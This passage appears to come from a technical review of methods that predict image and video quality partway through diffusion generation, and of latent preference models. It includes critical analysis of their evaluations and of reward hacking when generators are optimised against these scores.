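The quality scorers in the previous section need a finished image. When a user generates several images from one prompt and keeps the best, the program must therefore run every denoising step even for the images the user discards. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Guo, Wei and Jing, 2026) introduces Probe-Select, which reads the denoiser's activations after 20% of the steps and predicts the score that the finished image will get, so that the program can stop generating unpromising candidates.

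The denoiser already runs during generation, so its activations are available with almost no extra computation, whereas an existing photograph needs an additional pass. The method relies on the layout of a picture settling early. Guo and colleagues plotted the activations of Stable Diffusion 2 and found that, 20% of the way through generation, the third up-sampling block already showed the outlines and positions of the main objects, though the latent was still noisy. These outlines changed little afterwards. Some middle and late blocks of two transformers, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, behaved similarly.

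### The probe and its training

Probe-Select works as follows:

1. Run the generator for the first 20% of its steps.
2. Record the output of one layer (the third up-sampling block in Stable Diffusion 2).
3. Resize the output to a 48 × 48 grid and reduce its channels to 48 by principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of channels that vary most.
4. Feed the result and the current step to a small network, which outputs a vector u.
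5. If the scorer in question takes the prompt into account, combine u with an encoding of the prompt.
6. Output a predicted score between 0 and 1.

Each scorer has its own probe. Guo and colleagues train the probe to put images in the right order instead of matching their exact scores. For a batch of B images with true scores y and predicted scores ŷ, the ranking loss is

L_rank = −(1/B) · Σ_i log [ exp(ŷ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(ŷ_j/τ) ]

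The inner sum covers only the images j whose true score is more than a margin α below image i's. The loss is therefore low when each image's prediction is well above the predictions for the images it should outscore. Suppose τ is 0.1 and one image should outscore two others. If its prediction is 0.9 and theirs are 0.6 and 0.5, its term in the loss is −2.7. If its prediction is 0.5 and theirs are 0.6 and 0.9, its term is 4.0. The margin starts at 0.4 standard deviations of the true scores and shrinks during training, so the probe learns to separate very different images before it has to sort similar ones.

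The text-matching loss uses e_i, an encoding of the prompt that produced image i:

L_text = −(1/B) · Σ_i log [ exp(cos(u_i, e_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(u_i, e_j)/τ) ]

The inner sum covers every prompt in the batch. The loss is low when an image's vector is closer to its own prompt than to the others, so it trains the probe to match each half-finished image to its prompt. The total loss is L_rank + λ · L_text, with λ = 10.

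The text-matching loss greatly improves the predictions. In tests with FLUX.1-dev, the rank correlation between predicted and actual ImageReward scores was 0.66 without it, 0.79 with λ = 1 and 0.99 with λ = 10. Guo and colleagues conclude that visual cues alone aren't enough to predict a score that depends on the prompt.

### Correlations after 20% of the steps

For the training data, Guo and colleagues used 100,000 COCO captions. With each of four generators, they made five images per caption from different seeds (the numbers that fix the random starting noise), which gave 500,000 images per generator. They scored every finished image with eight automatic scorers. The test images come from separate COCO captions, also with five seeds each.

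CLIPScore and the two BLIP scores measure how well an image matches its prompt, while the aesthetic score measures only how attractive the image looks. ImageReward, PickScore and the two versions of HPS are preference models, whose scores reflect both. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the probe's prediction at 20% and the score of the finished image.

| Scorer | What it measures | Stable Diffusion 2 | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
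|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-ITM | Match to prompt | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CLIPScore | Match to prompt | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| BLIP-ITC | Match to prompt | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Aesthetic score | Looks | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ImageReward | Preference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | Preference | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| HPS v2.0 | Preference | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
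| HPS v2.1 | Preference | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

For Stable Diffusion 2, each of the eight correlations is the same to two decimal places at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the steps. All eight are lower at 10%, where the correlation for ImageReward is 0.70.

Guo and colleagues suggest that BLIP-ITM and ImageReward depend mostly on the overall composition, which settles early, while CLIPScore and HPS depend more on fine texture. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't easily explain why two scores from the same BLIP model that both measure how well an image matches its prompt differ by about 0.25 to 0.33.

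They also tried a method that needs no training. They decoded the estimate of the clean latent at 20% into a blurry preview and scored it with BLIP-ITM. This score's correlation with the final score was only about 0.52, probably because BLIP-ITM was trained on finished images.

### What early selection saves and gains

Suppose a generator takes 50 steps and a user wants the best of five images. Finishing all five takes 250 steps. Probe-Select runs 10 steps for each candidate, 50 in all, and then the remaining 40 steps for the one with the highest predicted score. The total is 90 steps, or 36% of the full cost. In general, if the check comes after a fraction η of the steps and the program keeps K of N candidates, the cost as a share of finishing them all is

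η + (1 − η) · K/N = 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.36

The formula leaves out the probe, which is tiny compared with the generator. The 64% saving applies only to someone who would otherwise finish all five images. Compared with generating a single image, Probe-Select takes 1.8 times as much computation.

The images chosen by the probe score higher than the average candidate. For Stable Diffusion 2, the average ImageReward was 0.49 across all five candidates and 1.59 for the one the probe chose. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it rose from 1.14 to 1.83. Choosing by predicted ImageReward also raised the other scores, though often only slightly. For example, the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 2's images rose from 5.26 to 5.37.

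These results are weak evidence about realism. The probe learns to predict quality scores from other models, and the same models then score the images it selects. No human raters evaluated the selected images. FID improved only from 25.26 to 25.01 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 23.72 to 23.64 for the Large version.

Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, asked people to judge images chosen partway through generation. Their method scores the blurry previews of eight candidates with ImageReward, keeping the best four after 25% of the steps and the best two after 50%. For SDXL, this raised the share of images that people judged to match the prompt from 53.1% to 71.3%. Finishing four images and keeping the one with the highest ImageReward score takes the same number of steps and reached 68.2%. Guimarães and Perona expect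 smaller gains for aesthetic quality, because fine detail appears late in generation. Gains in realism should also be smaller, to the extent that realism depends on details such as the texture of skin or hair.

### Ranking prompts or ranking seeds

To choose between seeds, a probe has to rank images made from the same prompt. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they computed the correlations among the five seeds of each caption or over all the test images together. Pooling all the images makes the task much easier, because some prompts score higher than others whatever the seed, and a predictor can reach a high correlation by recognising those prompts. In an analysis of several diffusion models, *Naïve PAINE* (2026) generated 20 images for each prompt and found that the average PickScore varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

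As an extreme example, suppose ten prompts have five seeds each, and every image from one prompt scores higher than every image from the next. A predictor that orders the prompts correctly but shuffles the seeds within each prompt at random would have an expected pooled correlation of 0.99, yet it would be useless for choosing a seed. Real scores overlap between prompts, so the effect is smaller in practice.

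*Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (Kim and Mills, 2026) presents a predictor that receives only the prompt and the starting noise, before any denoising. For DreamShaper, a fine-tuned version of SDXL, its pooled correlation with HPS v2 was 0.73. But using it to choose the best of 100 starting noises for each prompt raised the average score only from 0.3461 to 0.3464.

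Probe-Select's correlations seem to be pooled across captions too. With five seeds and no ties, a rank correlation can only take values 0.1 apart (1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on). An average of 0.99 within captions would therefore require the probe to put all five seeds in the right order for at least nine captions in ten.

The training also mostly compares images with different captions. As written, the ranking loss covers every image in a batch of 480. If the batches are random samples of the 450,000 training images, only about one of the 115,000 pairs in a batch shares a caption. Kim and Mills avoided this by building each batch from 12 prompts with about 20 noises each. The text-matching loss doesn't help separate seeds either, since it pulls all five images of a caption towards the same prompt encoding. Yet it raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.99.

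Probes also transferred surprisingly well between generators, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.98. A U-Net and a transformer share no activation channels, but the prompts are the same, so the probes may rely heavily on the prompt.

One result suggests that the prompt alone is not enough to predict the score. The probe receives the prompt at every step, so if the prompt were enough, the correlation should have been high from the start. But at 5% of the steps, the correlation for ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was only 0.29. However, Guo and colleagues describe saving activations for training only between 20% and 60% of the steps, so the probe may have failed at 5% because it had never seen such noisy activations.

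The probe must contain some information about individual seeds. The gains from selection are measured against the average of the five candidates for the same caption, so recognising easy prompts can't explain them. How much information it contains is harder to judge, because the gains look too large. When Guimarães and Perona finished four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and let ImageReward pick the best, the average score rose by 0.29, from 1.045 to 1.336. Probe-Select gained 0.69 on the same generator, even though it relied on early predictions to choose among five candidates. The prompts were different, which may account for some of the gap.

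Guo and colleagues' figures for FLUX.1-dev also conflict. In their main comparison, the best of five candidates averaged 1.79. In a separate experiment with 1,000 captions, the best of 10 averaged about 1.36 and the best of 100 about 1.45, although the average without selection was nearly the same in both experiments (0.92 and 0.95). More candidates should give a better result, and the paper doesn't explain why these scores are lower. They are still a real improvement over no selection, but they require more computation, since choosing from 100 candidates takes as much as finishing about 21 images.

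A correlation within each caption would settle the question, and computing it requires only the saved scores. *TIQA* (2026) does this kind of check on human ratings of images that contain text, computing the correlation between text quality and overall quality separately for each set of five seeds from one generator and one prompt. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) compares its method's ranking of seeds with the ranking by HPS. Guimarães and Perona report that when they discard half of eight seeds at 25% of the steps, they keep the best one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice, which is a useful signal but far from a near-perfect ranking.

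### Reading attention maps

*Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the score from the denoiser's cross-attention maps, one for each word of the prompt, instead of from a layer's activations. GenzIQA used the same kind of map to rate finished images. Early in a successful generation, the map for "cat" is concentrated where the cat will appear. In one failed example, the prompt asked for building blocks but the finished image had none, and the map for those words was spread thinly over the whole image.

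Diffusion Probe is a small convolutional network that takes the maps from step 5 of 25 as input, the same 20% point that Probe-Select uses. Cui and colleagues trained it on images from 15,000 COCO captions to predict ImageReward scores by minimising squared error, and tested it on 5,000 other captions. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation with the actual scores of 0.73 for SDXL, 0.76 for FLUX and 0.69 for Qwen-Image. The correlation was about 0.5 at step 1, and 0.03 higher at step 10 than at step 5.

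Cui and colleagues computed these correlations over all the test images pooled together, and they picked images that cover a wide range of quality. This makes ranking easier, since very good and very bad images are simple to tell apart. The practical gains were small. Choosing one of ten seeds raised the average ImageReward from 0.71 to 0.82 for SDXL and from 1.02 to 1.06 for FLUX. Choosing a seed this way took 42.62 seconds, about 29% of the 147 seconds needed to finish all ten images and close to the 28% that the compute formula predicts. In a user study, the probe reportedly agreed with people's preferences 74% of the time, though the paper's results table gives 76% to 84%.

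*Optimizing Resource Consumption in Diffusion Models through Hallucination Early Detection* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2024) had already used attention maps for a narrower prediction: whether an object named in the prompt will be missing from the finished image. If its method, HEaD, predicts a missing object, the program stops and starts again with a new seed. On the paper's prompts, such as "A {animal} and a {object}", Stable Diffusion 2 drew both things in only 59% of its images. HEaD's network takes the object's attention map and the blurry preview as input. In simulations based on the network's error rates, HEaD cut the average time needed to get a complete image by up to 12.66%, with the check at step 8 of 50. With attention maps alone, the best saving was 6.65%.

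A later version, HEaD+, handles harder prompts. Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, trained it on about 45,000 images with up to seven objects each. With four objects in the prompt, Stable Diffusion 2 drew all of them only 30.61% of the time, so stopping failed images early could save more time. The simulated time saving was 30% to 38% when the check ran between steps 5 and 16.

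HEaD+ also receives the name of the object as text. At step 25, the full network caught 76.95% of the missing objects. It caught 74.84% without the attention maps, 62.35% without the preview and 33.72% without the name, so the attention maps add little once the network has a preview. Guo and colleagues got poor results from giving previews to an ordinary scorer, but HEaD+ has the advantage of training on previews. Its target is also easier to check than a quality score, because an object detector can look for the object in the finished picture. However, a picture can look just as realistic without the object.

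## Predicting human preferences from noisy latents

Probe-Select and Diffusion Probe learn to predict the scores of existing quality models, whereas a preference model usually learns from human comparisons. People pick which of two images generated from the same prompt they prefer, and the model learns to give that image the higher score. Researchers also call it a reward model because they use its score to reward a generator during further training. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS are preference models that need a finished image. Several groups have now built preference models from diffusion models, which accept noisy latents, so developers can score an image partway through generation without decoding it.

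### Matching a noisy latent to its prompt

An early example is the Latent Reward Model (LRM), from Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*. It works as follows:

1. Encode an image into its latent and add noise from a randomly chosen step.
2. Run the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL on the latent and the prompt, and average the outputs of the down-sampling blocks and the bottleneck over all positions.
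3. Combine these averages into one vector, V.
4. Use the model's text encoder to turn the prompt into a vector T of the same length.
5. Output the cosine similarity of V and T, multiplied by a constant.

For the bottleneck, Zhang and colleagues also run the U-Net with an empty prompt and multiply the difference that the real prompt makes by 7.5. This makes the score depend more on whether the image matches the text.

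The training uses a standard formula for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If images A and B have scores S_A and S_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B))

and training raises this probability for the image that people chose. It adjusts the U-Net and the text encoder too, so the LRM's accuracy does not measure what Stable Diffusion's original features contain.

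The comparisons come from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection with 511,840 pairs in which people preferred one image. People compared clean images, but the LRM has to learn from noisy ones. If someone chose an image for its crisp detail, heavy noise hides that detail, and the other image may then look better. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the 168,539 pairs in which the preferred image scored at least as high as the other on two automatic measures of how well an image matches the prompt, and at most half a point lower on an aesthetic score.

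### Less confidence at higher noise

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the pairs and lower the model's confidence instead. Their model, DiNa-LRM, takes features from three of the first 12 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Four learned vectors collect information from the image and text features, and a small network turns the result into a score r.

DiNa-LRM uses Thurstone's model of comparisons, which dates from 1927. It assumes that a person's impression of an image is the image's score r plus a random error with variance σ². The probability that the person prefers A to B is then

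Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(2σ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below x. When the scores are equal, the result is 50%. Liu and colleagues let the variance grow with the noise level t, which runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise):

σ²(t) = 2t² + 0.01

Suppose image A scores 0.3 more than image B.

| Noise level t | Variance σ² | Divisor √(2σ²) | Probability that people prefer A |
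|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 1.29 | 1.61 | 57% |

The same difference in scores gives a nearly certain prediction when the images are clean and a probability close to 50% at t = 0.8. A large score difference in the wrong direction therefore adds less to the training loss when the pair is very noisy.

The network also receives t, so it can partly cancel this effect by giving noisier images more widely separated scores. Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest that it does. Across 1,000 pairs of images, the average gap between the scores of the preferred image and the other image rose from 0.27 at almost no noise to 1.41 at t = 0.8. With these averages, the formula gives 97% and 81%, a much smaller loss of confidence than in the table.

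Replacing the fixed variance with a growing one modestly improved how often DiNa-LRM picked the preferred image, from 70.68% to 71.49% averaged over four benchmarks. Nearly all the gain came from one benchmark. Training on a range of noise levels made a bigger difference, since a version trained only on clean latents averaged 64.93%. Liu and colleagues also raised the average to 72.48% by combining features from three noise levels.

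### Reading a transformer without changing it

*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan et al., 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and adds 32 learned tokens, called registers, to the first 12 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The registers collect information from the image and prompt tokens but send none back, so the generator's output stays the same.

A small network then combines the registers with averaged features from three blocks and outputs a score. Removing the registers lowered accuracy from 68.32% to 64.29%. Training uses Thurstone's model with the growing variance from DiNa-LRM.

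The training labels come from two existing preference models, HPSv3 and ImageReward, not directly from people. Feng and colleagues used these teachers to rank images from 30,652 prompts, with four images per prompt. The Registers have a separate output for each teacher. Even a perfect copy of the teachers would repeat their mistakes. On a sample of 800 images, the Spearman correlation between the Registers' rankings of noisy latents and the teachers' rankings of the finished images was 0.76 to 0.83, and it hardly changed between noise levels 0.2 and 0.8.

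### Accuracy at high noise

Feng and colleagues compared all these models on 54,170 pairs from four benchmarks of human preferences, one of which shares its name with the ImageReward model. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model scores the preferred image higher, so guessing gives 50%. The latent models received images at noise level 0.8, where the latent is 20% image and 80% noise.

| Model | Input | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
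|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Clean image | 65.15 | 73.95 | 58.74 | 63.41 | 65.31 |
| PickScore | Clean image | 62.73 | 79.44 | 65.67 | 69.98 | 69.45 |
| HPSv2 | Clean image | 65.62 | 82.58 | 64.69 | 67.62 | 70.13 |
| HPSv3 | Clean image | 67.03 | 85.36 | 76.03 | 70.95 | 74.84 |
| LRM (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | Noisy latent | 55.88 | 64.80 | 52.37 | 52.46 | 56.38 |
| LRM (SDXL) | Noisy latent | 58.13 | 66.49 | 52.87 | 54.67 | 58.04 |
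| PAVRM | Noisy latent | 56.76 | 73.52 | 68.18 | 57.20 | 63.91 |
| Diffusion Probe | Noisy latent | 58.67 | 75.29 | 68.68 | 57.14 | 64.95 |
| DiNa-LRM | Noisy latent | 60.10 | 78.76 | 68.08 | 58.94 | 66.47 |
| Registers, HPSv3 output | Noisy latent | 61.84 | 78.46 | 69.96 | 61.41 | 67.92 |
| Registers, ImageReward output | Noisy latent | 63.32 | 75.73 | 63.20 | 62.61 | 66.22 |
| Registers, both outputs added | Noisy latent | 63.12 | 78.10 | 69.10 | 62.95 | 68.32 |

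The best version of the Registers beats every other latent model on three benchmarks, but DiNa-LRM leads by 0.7 points on HPDv2. The Registers' ImageReward output scores slightly lower than DiNa-LRM on average and much lower on HPDv3. HPSv3, one of the Registers' two teachers, scores 6.5 points higher than they do on average, but it works from the clean image.

Noise accounts for part of that gap. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, DiNa-LRM averaged 71.49% at noise level 0.4, about five points more than in the table. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used almost no noise (0.5%). Its preference model, built from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and trained on the same data as HPSv3, slightly outperformed HPSv3 on all four of the paper's benchmarks, for example by 77.6% to 76.9% on HPDv3. Training adjusted the whole transformer, so this result shows that a diffusion model is a good starting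 point for a preference model, but is weaker evidence about the diffusion model's original features.

The models in the table also learned from different data. LRM learned from filtered Pick-a-Pic pairs, whose images mostly come from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, while DiNa-LRM learned from about 800,000 pairs in HPDv3, which is also the source of one benchmark. Diffusion Probe learned to predict ImageReward scores. PAVRM learned from videos, so Feng and colleagues rebuilt it for images.

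The training data could explain much of LRM's weakness. Liu and colleagues also built a version of DiNa-LRM on SDXL to compare it with LRM on the same generator. DiNa-LRM scored 21 points higher on HPDv3 (74.87% against 53.80%) but only half a point higher on ImageReward. Liu and colleagues credit their training formula, but DiNa-LRM's largest advantage is on HPDv3, the dataset it was trained on.

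All these accuracies were measured on finished images with added noise, not on partly generated images. Feng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the Registers also work during generation. At each step, they moved the latent slightly in the direction that would raise the Registers' score. This increased the finished images' average HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 10.70 without changing the generator. Doing this only in the first 18 of 42 steps, at noise levels above 0.8, kept about 80% of the gain.

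### What a preference combines

Someone who prefers one image to another may like its colours, find it closer to the prompt, or notice that the other image has a distorted hand, but the label records only the choice. Zhang and colleagues automatically scored the images in Pick-a-Pic for aesthetics and match to the prompt. Nearly half of the preferred images had a lower aesthetic score than the rejected image, about 40% had a lower prompt-match score, and over 70% scored lower on at least one of the two.

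As a result, the choice of training pairs affects what a preference model rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained the LRM on four versions of the data, which differed in how much lower the preferred image's aesthetic score could be than the rejected image's. They measured how closely differences in the LRM's score followed differences in the aesthetic score and in CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

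| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | Correlation with aesthetic score | Correlation with CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511,840 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Preferred image no less attractive | 101,573 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Up to 0.5 points less attractive | 168,539 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Up to 1 point less attractive | 201,885 | −0.12 | 0.45 |

All four models learned from choices made by the same people, but the model trained with the strictest filter scored images mostly on beauty, while the one trained with the loosest filter scored them mostly on how well they followed the prompt.

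The four benchmarks record which image people preferred, not which one looked more like a photograph, so none of them isolates realism. Liu and colleagues found that DiNa-LRM tends to score an attractive image with small errors above a plainer one that follows the prompt exactly.

Some newer models separate some of the qualities that human preference scores combine. Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, trained DeFlowCritic mainly on how well an image matches its prompt. They generated images with GPT-Image-1.5, threw out the 25% to 30% that had mistakes, visible flaws or an unwanted style, and wrote altered prompts for each of the roughly 5,000 that remained. If the image shows a pink cat and yellow scissors, the correct prompt has a target score of 1, a prompt with one wrong colour 0.75, and a prompt with two wrong colours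 0.5. Each comparison uses the same image, so beauty can't explain the difference in target scores. For video, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LatSearch*, predict separate scores for visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. None of the latent models covered here has a separate score for realism.

### Training a generator to raise the score

A preference score only approximates what people like. If developers train a generator to raise that score, the generator may learn to make images that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking.

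Feng and colleagues compared two ways of training generators to raise HPSv3 scores. ReFL scores the finished image with HPSv3 and adjusts the generator through its last denoising steps. Their own method uses the Registers' HPSv3 output to adjust the generator through nearly every step. They checked the results with MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA, two automatic measures of image quality not used in training.

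| Generator | Training | HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | None | 8.55 | 73.2 | 0.694 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | ReFL | 10.84 | 67.0 | 0.512 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Registers | 11.57 | 74.9 | 0.726 |
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 9.89 | 72.9 | 0.669 |
| FLUX.1-dev | ReFL | 12.00 | 56.8 | 0.428 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Registers | 12.38 | 74.4 | 0.648 |

ReFL raised the target score on both generators, but both quality measures fell sharply. The Registers gave a larger increase with little or no loss of quality, though CLIP-IQA fell slightly on FLUX.1-dev. When Feng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with the ImageReward output instead, both quality measures ended slightly lower than the original generator's. They used a validation set to choose the final version of each model, so the table doesn't show what happens if training continues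 too long.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise DiNa-LRM's score and tracked PickScore, which was not part of the training. Both scores rose at first, but as training continued, PickScore stalled or declined, and the generator began to add people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. It also drifted towards an anime style unless the prompt asked for a photograph. This is a serious failure for anyone who wants realistic pictures, and a preference score may not reveal it.

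Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with either DiT-Reward or HPSv3, then had GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rate the images separately for realism, visual quality, detail and match to the prompt. The DiT-Reward version had higher overall ratings at all 18 checkpoints and did better on realism, visual quality and detail, while the HPSv3 version followed prompts slightly better. No people rated the images, and GPT-5 found only a small gain over the original generator, with average ratings of 7.29 for the original, 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3. Gemini-3-Flash's averages were 6.53, 7.02 and 6.61.

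Both versions showed reward hacking at a similar stage. Faces became stiff and front-facing, and invented details accumulated. HPSv3 pushed the generator towards strong contrast and saturated colours, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours and unrequested faces. DiT-Reward's own score kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked.

Khan and colleagues found that rewarding a model for one quality can harm others. When they rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only for drawing the right objects, its score on a test of complex prompts rose from 18.10 to 22.70, but its HPSv3 score fell from 6.66 to 4.45. Adding a reward for beauty raised the aesthetic score from 5.51 to 6.91 but lowered the prompt score to 12.50. With DeFlowCritic, the prompt score was 21.44 and the HPSv3 score 8.07. Because DeFlowCritic's scores are less reliable on very noisy latents, they first remove some of the noise with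 the generator and then score the result.

A model that scores latents is also specific to one autoencoder. When Zhang and colleagues used the Stable Diffusion 1.5 version of LRM to train Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same encoder, its GenEval score rose from 48.59 to 56.01. When they used it to train SDXL, which has a different encoder, the GenEval score fell from 49.40 to 40.85.

### Videos and the limits of a fixed score

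Latent scores are especially attractive for video, because decoding dozens of frames takes a lot of memory. An early system, *DOLLAR* (2024), trains a small network to predict HPSv2 or PickScore scores from latents. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgments instead. Professional annotators labelled generated videos of people according to whether the motion was acceptable. The paper's model, PAVRM, uses the first eight blocks of the video generator Wan2.1 and classified about 84% of test videos correctly, with similar accuracy at low and high noise. The researchers had left out borderline videos, which makes the task easier than judging an ordinary mixture.

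Mi and colleagues then trained the generator to raise PAVRM's score, alternating with ordinary training on real videos to limit reward hacking. Thirty professional participants made 2,250 comparisons and preferred the resulting videos to those from three other training methods. This is some of the best evidence that a latent score can lead to improvements people notice, though it concerns overall video quality.

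In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) show how quickly such training can fail. They trained a smaller version of Wan2.1 to raise a fixed latent score. Without ordinary training alongside, the videos blurred by about step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. With ordinary training, the average score rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, but a measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and a measure of image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. The paper's figures for step 500 differ between tables (image quality is 67.07 in one and 60.01 in another), so the size of the decline at that point is uncertain.

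Su and colleagues also compared the scores of real and generated videos at the same noise level. Before this training, generated latents averaged 0.666 and real ones 0.551. After 500 steps, the averages were 0.753 and 0.554. The features that the score uses separated the two groups almost perfectly, yet the model gave the generated videos higher scores. A score like this can't measure realism, even if it predicts preferences accurately.

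They trace the failure to the generator producing videos outside the range the preference model was trained on. A latent score is especially vulnerable because the latent is scored without being decoded, so small changes to it can raise the score directly. Their method, CoRe, keeps retraining the preference model on the generator's latest videos, together with pairs of better and worse real videos. The generator also gets no further reward once its video scores as high as the matching real one. The average over six quality measures rose from 81.38 to 84.05, and motion improved, but image quality, at 64.40, was still lower than before training.

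Another remedy is to penalise visible errors directly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that many preference scores lead to visibly flawed images when used to train image generators, and that combining several scores only partly solves the problem. Adding a small model trained to recognise such flaws made the images more realistic.
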